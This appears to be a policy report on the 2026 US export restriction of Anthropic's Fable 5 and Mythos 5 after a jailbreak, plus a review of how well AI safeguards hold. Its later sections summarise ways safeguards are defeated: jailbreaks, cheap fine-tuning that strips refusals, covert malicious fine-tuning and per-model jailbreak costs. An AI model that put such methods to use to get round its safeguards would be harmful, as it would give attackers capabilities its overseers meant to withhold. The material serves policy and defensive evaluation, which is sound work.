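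Anthropic also argued that Commerce's apparent standard was impossible to meet. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the company doubted that any developer could rule out narrow ones. It wrote that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts", but that this action did not follow such a process. Amodei had called for the government to have this power in an essay days earlier, along with protections against political favouritism.

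On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic's position in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was more skeptical. It argued that Anthropic designed Fable 5 to refuse even safe-looking cyber questions because most of them also have offensive uses. On that view, anyone who got answers to such questions had defeated the safeguards, whatever the answers were. The post also said that weaker models could probably spot a flaw in a short piece of code selected for them, but that, unlike Mythos, they probably could not scan a whole codebase on their own.

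As the post says, the safeguards failed at what Anthropic had set them to do. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would gain little. Such a failure is evidence that worse ones may follow, but it does not by itself show that the model gave anyone a dangerous ability. The seriousness of the jailbreak therefore depends on its marginal capability, meaning what it let a user do that other available tools did not. Lutnick's letter, as Bloomberg described it, gave no reasons that an outsider could check against this standard.

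Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by hostility towards Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general, told Breaking Defense that even if the security concern was legitimate, the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta against Anthropic". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts make the suspicion reasonable but do not prove it. Hegseth did not issue the letter, and Amazon, which had a financial stake in Anthropic's success, had little reason to invent a problem. Shanahan also said that companies currently in the administration's favour had now seen how quickly it could damage their business, which is true whatever the motive was.

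### Twelve questions from Congress

On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). The other signatories were Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Their questions covered five subjects:

- The law. Did Commerce act under section 744.22(b), and under what other authorities? Did it follow the interagency and public-notice process that, according to the members, the 2018 statute requires before it identifies an emerging technology?
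- The evidence. What was the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk? Which technical evaluations supported it, and who prepared them? Did other public models, including open-weight ones, have the same capability, and had Commerce tested them all against one standard?
- The warning. When did officials first raise their concerns with the developer, and did they ask it to pause or fix the model before sending the letter?
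- The way out. What criteria would Commerce use to withdraw the requirement, restore public access or grant a license, and who would decide?
- Other developers. Had Commerce sent similar letters to anyone else, or did it plan to, and would it make a general rule after public comment?

The question about other models matters most for deciding how to treat derived versions. If no other public model had the cyber ability of the two Anthropic products, BIS could defend restricting both because of what their shared base could do. If other unrestricted models could do the same things, something else had to explain the different treatment, such as the quality of the safeguards, the choice of users or the developer's conduct. The members asked what "principled distinctions, if any" the department was drawing.

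They requested a response by June 26. That day, Lutnick sent Anthropic his second letter, which gave some indication of what Commerce wanted from the company but did not present the evidence behind the first.

### The letter of June 26

By then, technical staff from Anthropic had spent two weeks in almost daily talks with officials. (The two letters are dated 14 days apart, although Mayer Brown puts the gap at one week.) Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Cairncross joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on June 15 and that Lutnick held regular calls with the company. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, later met Lutnick in person, and Lutnick addressed the second letter to him. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei's decision to stay largely out of them had reduced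 friction.

He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Under his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a license to export the model to "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that Annex A listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

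The letter stated that Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that the remaining requirements stayed "in effect until further notice". The letter did not change Fable 5's status.

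#### Why Mythos 5 came first

Commerce did not explain in the letter why it freed the version with fewer safeguards first. Most likely, it was judging the risk of diversion, which depends on how likely a forbidden user is to get access and what that user could do with the model. Mythos 5 would be more useful to such a user than Fable 5, but Anthropic could limit it to about a hundred organisations that officials had approved by name. Almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its classifiers had to stop every hostile user who tried to get past them.

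On this reading, the "appropriate safeguards" for Mythos 5 must have been mostly measures other than classifiers. They could have included checking the partners, securing their accounts and monitoring their use of the model, but the published extracts do not specify them. Wingrove and Metz reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, as did Axios.

The timing also fits a simpler explanation. Officials could approve a list of users as soon as they trusted the names on it, whereas Anthropic had to train a new classifier for Fable 5 and government researchers had to test it. Officials also had reason to act quickly on Mythos 5, since the partners used it to defend their systems. Wingrove and Metz infer from the continued restriction on Fable 5 that the government was still wary of making the technology broadly available, even with limits. These explanations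 could all be true.

Under the list approach, a foreign engineer at a company in Annex A could use Mythos 5 without a license, but Anthropic still needed one before letting the same engineer use Fable 5, the more restricted version. The same was true of Anthropic's own foreign employees. If the two products shared one set of weights, those employees could now work with the weights as part of Mythos 5 but not as part of Fable 5. The anomaly probably did no harm in the four days it lasted, because someone with Mythos 5 had little reason to want Fable 5. Still, writing a license requirement around product names is awkward when the products share a model.

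Semafor described the listed organisations as US institutions and reported that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would get access. European officials and other US allies were frustrated at having to depend on Washington's decisions.

### The letter of June 30

Lutnick's third letter withdrew the license requirement for both products, 18 days after he had imposed it. The letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane lists as looking for and addressing security risks, cooperating with officials on standards for its current and future models, and reporting malicious activity. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, also reports that the commitment on standards covers future models.

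These commitments bind Anthropic but not anyone else who obtains or imitates its models. The promise about future releases applies to Anthropic's next model whether the company trains it from scratch or derives it from an old one, which avoids the doubt over whether the license requirement covered derived versions under other names.

Anthropic said that under the agreement it would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test them before a broad release. It would also quickly report significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it built in response, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report.

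| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Stated grounds or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License for every destination and foreign person | Same | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; control of emerging technology |
| June 26 | No change | No license for listed entities, their foreign employees or Anthropic's | "Appropriate safeguards", trusted recipients and cooperation on releases |
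| June 30 | No license | No license | Detecting risks, cooperating on standards and reporting malicious activity |

Commerce kept the right to restore the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane objects that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's customers, who had lost a service they were paying for, received no protection either. The law firm's criticism is fair, but the same flexibility let Commerce end the restrictions within three weeks, and a formal rule would probably have taken much longer to repeal.

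Fable 5 became available worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only for the US organisations approved on June 26. The company said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and international partners. No license requirement remained, but officials still helped decide who received Mythos 5.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The word "approve" is surprising because Anthropic did not need approval under the June 2 order. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but said the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's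 proposed rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. He also found it inconsistent for BIS to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while permitting sales of advanced chips to China.

### Kessler's testimony

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the first letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. S&P Global reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model."

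Kessler said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send an is-informed letter. The four House members had also asked whether Commerce had followed the separate process for identifying an emerging technology, and Kessler's description of how BIS normally issues letters does not settle that. That question matters because Lutnick had relied on the emerging-technology power as well as on section 744.22(b).

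When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own evaluators thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when Commerce restricted it.

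The two statements could be consistent. CAISI may have formed its view after June 12, or it may have thought the safeguards strong overall and the Amazon technique a real gap. Commerce may also have cared more about what the underlying model could do than about how well its safeguards worked, which would fit Kessler's reference to "the dissemination of the model". Each explanation would imply a different test for the next pair of products, and Kessler's reported testimony does not indicate which is right.

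Members of both parties questioned the approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But when asked whether the administration would set public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he said, "I think that's going to happen," according to MLex.

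### Voluntary releases and later rules

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows that the government could get a staged release without requiring a license. On June 26, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI announced that it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government. Wingrove and Metz report that, at the government's request, OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners that officials had approved. The company called this a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. Axios reports that OpenAI also said such government reviews were not sustainable.

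As with Mythos 5, the government knew or approved the first recipients by name. The legal position differed because OpenAI had agreed to a request, whereas Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by ignoring Lutnick's letter. It is debatable how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was, since it came two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's models offline.

Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, given that the executive order's process is voluntary. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignored that process, and that companies were now aware of this. Spencer Fane concludes that the framework is coercive in practice. This is more convincing as a prediction of how developers will behave than as a statement of law, because declining to take part is not itself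 a violation and BIS would still need a legal basis for any letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a measure about advanced chips and servers. The rule gives AI developers no criteria for safeguards or for deciding who may use a less restricted model. The public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

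The June letters are of some use to a developer that wants to release a guarded public version of a model and a less restricted version for partners. Commerce was more willing to accept weaker safeguards when it knew the recipients, and it wanted the developer to share information and cooperate on later releases. But the letters apply only to Commerce's dealings with Anthropic, and they leave out the facts another company would need to compare its models with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June, Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat it saw, the steps that would reduce it and how likely other models were to face similar restrictions.

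## How much safeguards reduce misuse, for hosted models and for released weights

Commerce published no evidence with its June letters, but developers and outside researchers have published a good deal about how well safeguards work. That depends mostly on whether the user has the model's weights. Expert testers spent days attacking the safeguards around Fable 5 and made only limited progress. Someone who has a model's weights can usually train away its refusals within hours, for very little money.

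### What Fable 5's safeguards hold back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", so any difference between them comes from outside the weights. Blocked cybersecurity requests usually go to Claude Opus 4.8, so the gap in cybersecurity ability between that model and Mythos 5 is a fair measure of what the classifiers withhold when they work.

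| Test | What the score counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Steps completed towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model found a flaw and used it at least to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known vulnerabilities reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

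The two models reproduce known flaws about equally well, but one is much better than the other at turning flaws into working attacks. The Firefox test is easier than a real attack because it leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. The model took over one company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, but it failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the result is limited evidence of how the model would perform against well-guarded ones.

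Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model does not meet the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

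The strongest evidence for that concern came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six pairs, each with a biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. The sample was small, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

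Mythos 5 keeps its trained refusals even though it is described as "without safeguards." On a broad set of harmful requests in seven languages, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.1 percent of the time and Fable 5 96.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The classifiers add almost no protection outside the few subjects they cover. For some of its weapons tests, Anthropic used a third version, trained to be helpful without refusing, which no customer receives.

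### How the defences work together

The check on cybersecurity requests has two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. This saves money because the more expensive classifier runs only on traffic the probe has flagged. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI models.

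When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user sees a notice. A company that connects its software directly to the model gets a refusal with a stated reason, unless it has turned on this fallback. Either way, an attacker learns that the request triggered a classifier, which helps somewhat in planning the next attempt. The fallback mainly benefits innocent users, who still get a competent answer.

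In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes developing exploits and testing whether an attacker could break into a network. Security professionals do this dual-use work every day, but the classifiers cannot tell who has permission. The classifiers should allow "benign" uses, such as debugging and fixing known flaws. "Low-risk dual use" falls in between and includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The company would like to allow most of this but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.

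Anthropic says that what the Amazon technique unlocked falls within this margin, where a small failure should do little harm. It reports that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit as Fable 5. This is fairly good evidence that the technique added little capability in that one case, but it doesn't show what a better jailbreak would release.

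Monitoring works more slowly, because an attacker can spread a project over many requests that look harmless until someone examines them together. Anthropic therefore required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports. Business customers often want a supplier to keep none of their data. For Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the model with no retention until it can offer a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Until then, preventing misuse by those customers depends more on the live classifiers, because investigators have no stored conversations to review.

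### How well the hosted safeguards have held

Anthropic says that the classifier it trained against the Amazon technique blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure is the developer's own and covers one technique, so it does not measure how the classifier handles a new one.

A rate per attempt can also make a defence sound stronger than it is. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

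1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real misuse attempts are not independent, and a developer has reason to close an account that triggers the classifier dozens of times. Blocking and monitoring therefore reduce misuse much more together than separately.

Anthropic also ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 with the classifiers on. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, or steps of work, of a possible 300, so the stronger model did some work before the block. In another internal test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short offensive task. It succeeded on 73 percent of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. Some of the tasks were simple enough to have innocent uses.

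#### Outside testers

Outside testers had mixed results before the June 9 release:

- The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak within a few hours that drew answers to single offensive questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. The institute was still testing at release, and it warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models.
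- A public bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks, each good for one simple task, and no universal jailbreak. They were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.
- A private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.
- The testing company Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It had found the approach on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.
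- An unnamed partner tried single harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

Publicly known tricks did very little, but skilled people with several days did rather better. The bounties probably understate what a serious attacker could do, because participants could not automate their attacks through a direct connection to the model.

An independent study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It ran automated attacks for 7,826 harmful purposes and had three other models judge the apparent successes. Both tested models resisted most attacks, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies caused most of the failures.

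On June 30, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The public had been able to use it for only about three days, because Anthropic had taken it offline on June 12. The evidence for the statement therefore comes mostly from testers working under time limits. Computer Weekly reports that the UK institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, although the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to hold indefinitely.

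The September statement about Fable 5.1 is weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and its counterpart, Mythos 5.1, says the company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the highest of five levels on a draft scale it is developing with partners. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily attackers can discover and use it. A jailbreak that worked across a whole class of tasks could therefore score below critical if it was secret and hard to use.

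### The cost in refused requests

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to iTnews. Because attackers are rare, even a low trigger rate can mean that most triggers interrupt legitimate users. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attack and that the classifiers trigger in 5 percent of sessions. Even if they catch every attack, only one trigger in 500 involves an attacker.

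The classifier that Anthropic added in June made this worse for programmers, because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Biologists were affected most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. By August 7, this had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

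For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives. Some of that reduction comes from a policy change rather than greater accuracy. Anthropic now lets any customer use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks exploit writing and the search for flaws in compiled programs, and considers the latter more typical of attackers. In June, the Amazon technique mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, which Anthropic allowed in a more capable model by September. If a regulator counts every bypass as a failure, the count therefore depends partly on what the developer chose to block.

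### What happens to trained refusals in released weights

Classifiers, fallback and monitoring do not protect weights that someone has downloaded or stolen. The Anthropic system card says that a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Once someone has the weights, the remaining protections are the refusals that the developer trained into the model and any gaps that the developer left in its knowledge.

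Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals at little cost. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish report fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat on a single graphics processor for less than $200. The model then refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests on two sets of test questions and performed about as well as before on general tests.

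In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested a smaller Llama 2 model on 330 harmful instructions. The model followed 0.3 percent of them before fine-tuning and about 80 percent after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

The experiments used weaker models than today's and measured whether the models would answer, not whether the answers would help anyone do harm. But the reason for the result has not changed. Refusal training teaches a model when not to use a skill it already has, so removing the refusal is much easier than teaching the skill.

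Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers used the company's own training tools to fine-tune the larger model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how they trained it not to refuse, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they gave it practice tasks and a web browser, and for cybersecurity they had it solve hacking challenges.

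Even after this treatment, the model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It scored slightly higher than other open-weight models on some biology tests but did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI released it partly because of these results.

The study assumed that an attacker would defeat gpt-oss's safeguards, so it isn't evidence in their favour, though it is sometimes read that way. The release looked acceptable because the model's underlying abilities were limited. The same reasoning would count against releasing the weights of Mythos 5, whose underlying abilities Anthropic considers dangerous. This reasoning also goes out of date quickly, because better training methods can increase what an attacker gets from published weights, which the developer cannot withdraw.

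#### Other ways of deriving a model

Refusals can also change when nobody is trying to remove them. A student model learns to refuse only if its training examples include refusals, and someone collecting useful answers from a teacher model has good reason to discard those. Hammoud and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that common merging methods can pass on one parent model's poor safety training along with the desired skills. Quantization is meant to preserve behaviour and usually does so roughly, but the maker still has to check the refusals afterwards.

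### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned a skill, an attacker must teach it from the beginning rather than uncover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents that might help someone create biological threats. They found documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to examine them. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

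The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well on everything else the researchers measured. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. According to the study, they resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times better than models protected by methods applied after training.

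The 300 million tokens come to about 0.05 percent of the original training text. That is more than a casual attacker would collect but much less than a well-funded laboratory could, so the filter makes the knowledge harder to obtain but not impossible. The models were also small, and a larger one might infer some of the missing material from the ordinary biology in its training text.

Filtering has another weakness that is easier to exploit. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a user who connects such a model to a search engine may recover some of what the filter removed, if that information is public. Filtering probably suits biology, where particular facts matter, better than cybersecurity. Writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as writing and debugging software, and few developers would want to remove those skills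 from a model.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so filtering the training data could not have produced the difference between them. A developer that wanted a filtered public model and an unfiltered one for partners would have to train two models, or train one on filtered data and later train a copy on the dangerous material. An exporter could then truthfully say that the public model's weights are less capable, which Anthropic could not say of Fable 5's.

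### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards hard to remove from models that have learned the dangerous material. Tamirisa and colleagues' *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a training method that repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. In the researchers' tests, the protected models withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

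That durability depended heavily on the test. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attacker's fine-tuning, sometimes only a different random starting point, could defeat a defence that had looked strong. An attacker can try many settings and keep the best one, so a defence that holds on average may still give little protection.

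Work in 2026 has focused on fairer comparisons. *TamperBench* (2026), by Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and searches for the attacker's best settings in each case. Some defences did better than others, but a benchmark can only include known attacks, and a released model must also withstand attacks invented later. Developers cannot yet rely on any tamper-resistance method as much as they can rely on keeping the weights on their own servers.

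### Fine-tuning offered as a hosted service

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them, and the customer uses the new version over the internet. The developer can inspect the examples before training, test the finished model, run classifiers on requests and answers, monitor the customer's use, and delete the model if something goes wrong.

Fine-tuning can still weaken a model's refusals. In the experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the share of harmful instructions it followed from 1.8 percent to about 89 percent. A developer could catch such examples by reading them, but data not meant to be harmful poses a harder problem. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on a popular public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the share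 rose from about 5 percent to about 32 percent. Mixing in examples of refusals reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the data. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson picked out 100 harmless-looking examples that they expected to weaken a Llama 2 model's refusals. After training on these, the model complied with more than 70 percent of harmful requests, compared with fewer than 20 percent after training on 100 examples chosen at random. A hospital or law firm could therefore weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, and a person reading the training file might see nothing wrong.

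A deliberate attacker can hide harmful training from a provider's checks. Halawi and colleagues, in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), built a training set for GPT-4 in which no single example looked harmful. After training on it, the model acted on harmful instructions 99 percent of the time. Data inspection, safety tests and classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs all failed to detect the attack. This is one attack on an older system, and developers have had time to study it. It still shows that a provider cannot rely on checking the training file, and that its other checks can fail at the same time.

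Fine-tuning may also interfere with the classifiers. Anthropic's probes read the internal activity of a particular model, and training changes that activity, so a provider using such a probe would have to check that it still worked on each customer's version. A classifier that reads only the conversation does not have this problem, although a customer may train the model to write in ways that the classifier does not recognise.

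The weaknesses this table lists under hosted fine-tuning are easier to correct than those under possession of the weights, because the provider can still fix or withdraw a hosted model.

| Safeguard | Hosted access | Hosted fine-tuning | Possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and fallback | Keep working, though skilled users may find jailbreaks | Keep working, but the provider must recheck them on each new version | Gone unless the holder chooses to run them |
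| Monitoring and account closure | Work, if the provider retains enough data | Work, and can also cover training files | Gone |
| Trained refusals | Stay in place, though jailbreaks may get past them | May weaken, even with harmless data | Removable at low cost |
| Tamper-resistant training | Adds little, since the user cannot alter the weights | May slow the loss of refusals | May raise the cost of removal, but results vary with the attack |
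| Filtered training data | Holds unless the user or a search tool supplies the missing facts | Holds against small amounts of training | Holds against modest fine-tuning, but not against unlimited retraining |

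## Testing a derived model against its base and against other models

The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. These descriptions are of limited use to a regulator deciding whether a derived model needs the same license as its base. The regulator would have to compare the two models on the same task, then compare both with what a foreign user could already get elsewhere.

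### Running the comparison

The first step is to name a harmful task and define success. "Cyberattack" is too broad. A usable task might be to produce an exploit that works on an isolated test machine, given a program's source code and no hint about where the flaws are. The starting material affects the result, because a model that can explain a flaw when shown the twenty relevant lines may not find it in a million lines of code.

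The testers would then measure four things:

- the base model with its safeguards off;
- the derived model with its safeguards off;
- the derived model with its safeguards on, as a customer would get it;
- the best models and other tools already available.

To turn off a closed model's safeguards, the developer has to disable its classifiers and supply a version trained not to refuse, because an outside tester can't do either without the developer. In June, Anthropic promised the government early access that covers independent capability tests, with company staff working alongside the evaluators, but it did not expressly promise a version with the safeguards removed.

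Each model should get the same software tools, computing budget and number of hours from equally skilled people. If a team spends a week on the base model and an afternoon on the derived one, the gap between the scores partly reflects the difference in effort. The budget for the guarded model has to include jailbreak attempts, and the testers should try equally hard to jailbreak the alternatives. If the developer plans to send weights abroad, the budget also has to cover fine-tuning, since the recipient could fine-tune the model.

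Three subtractions then give the results:

lost capability = base score − derived score with safeguards off

blocked capability = derived score with safeguards off − derived score with safeguards on

marginal capability = derived score − score of the best available alternative

Marginal capability depends on the derived model's score, measured with safeguards on for hosted access and with safeguards off for a transfer of weights.

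Suppose a base model completes 70 of 100 tasks and the best alternative completes 25. The base model's developer makes three derived models: a copy with the same weights and added safeguards, a small translation model, and a version fine-tuned to write exploits.

| Derived model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Lost | Blocked | Marginal, hosted access | Marginal, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
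| Guarded copy | 70 | 15 | 0 | 55 | None | 45 |
| Translation model | 30 | 5 | 40 | 25 | None | 5 |
| Exploit writer | 85 | 60 | −15 | 25 | 35 | 60 |

The guarded copy keeps all of the base model's abilities, so its weights should be treated the same way as the base model's, but a customer using the hosted version gets less from it than from the best alternative. The translation model's weights add only a little to what is already available, provided that the testers have tried to train the missing ability back. The exploit writer is more capable than its base model, and its classifiers let too much through. Counting training compute would barely distinguish the exploit writer from the guarded copy.

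Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so no test is needed to know that their lost capability is zero. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a full exploit about ten times as often as Opus 4.8, the fallback model. This difference gives a rough idea of what the classifiers block. To find the marginal capability of Mythos 5, a tester would also need the score of the best model from any other company, tested with the same effort.

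#### Choosing the alternatives

The industry has no settled way to choose the baseline. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this kind of "baselining challenge" an open question that common practices across companies might help to resolve. (The Forum is an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

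Comparing a model against other models can be circular. If two companies offer equally dangerous hosted models, each can point to the other and report a marginal capability of zero, even though a government could make the capability unavailable by restricting both services. Open-weight models are different because nobody can withdraw them. A regulator could therefore report two figures, one against the best open-weight model and one against the best model of any kind, and give the first more weight when considering an industry-wide rule. The second is more useful for deciding whether restricting one company alone would achieve anything.

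Availability also depends on other companies' safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports running the same attacks on four hosted models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a search costing more than $14,200 found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can use Grok instead, so a baseline measured with Grok's safeguards intact would be too low. These figures measure only safeguards, though, and a model that is easy to jailbreak may also be less capable.

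### The Amazon findings on other models

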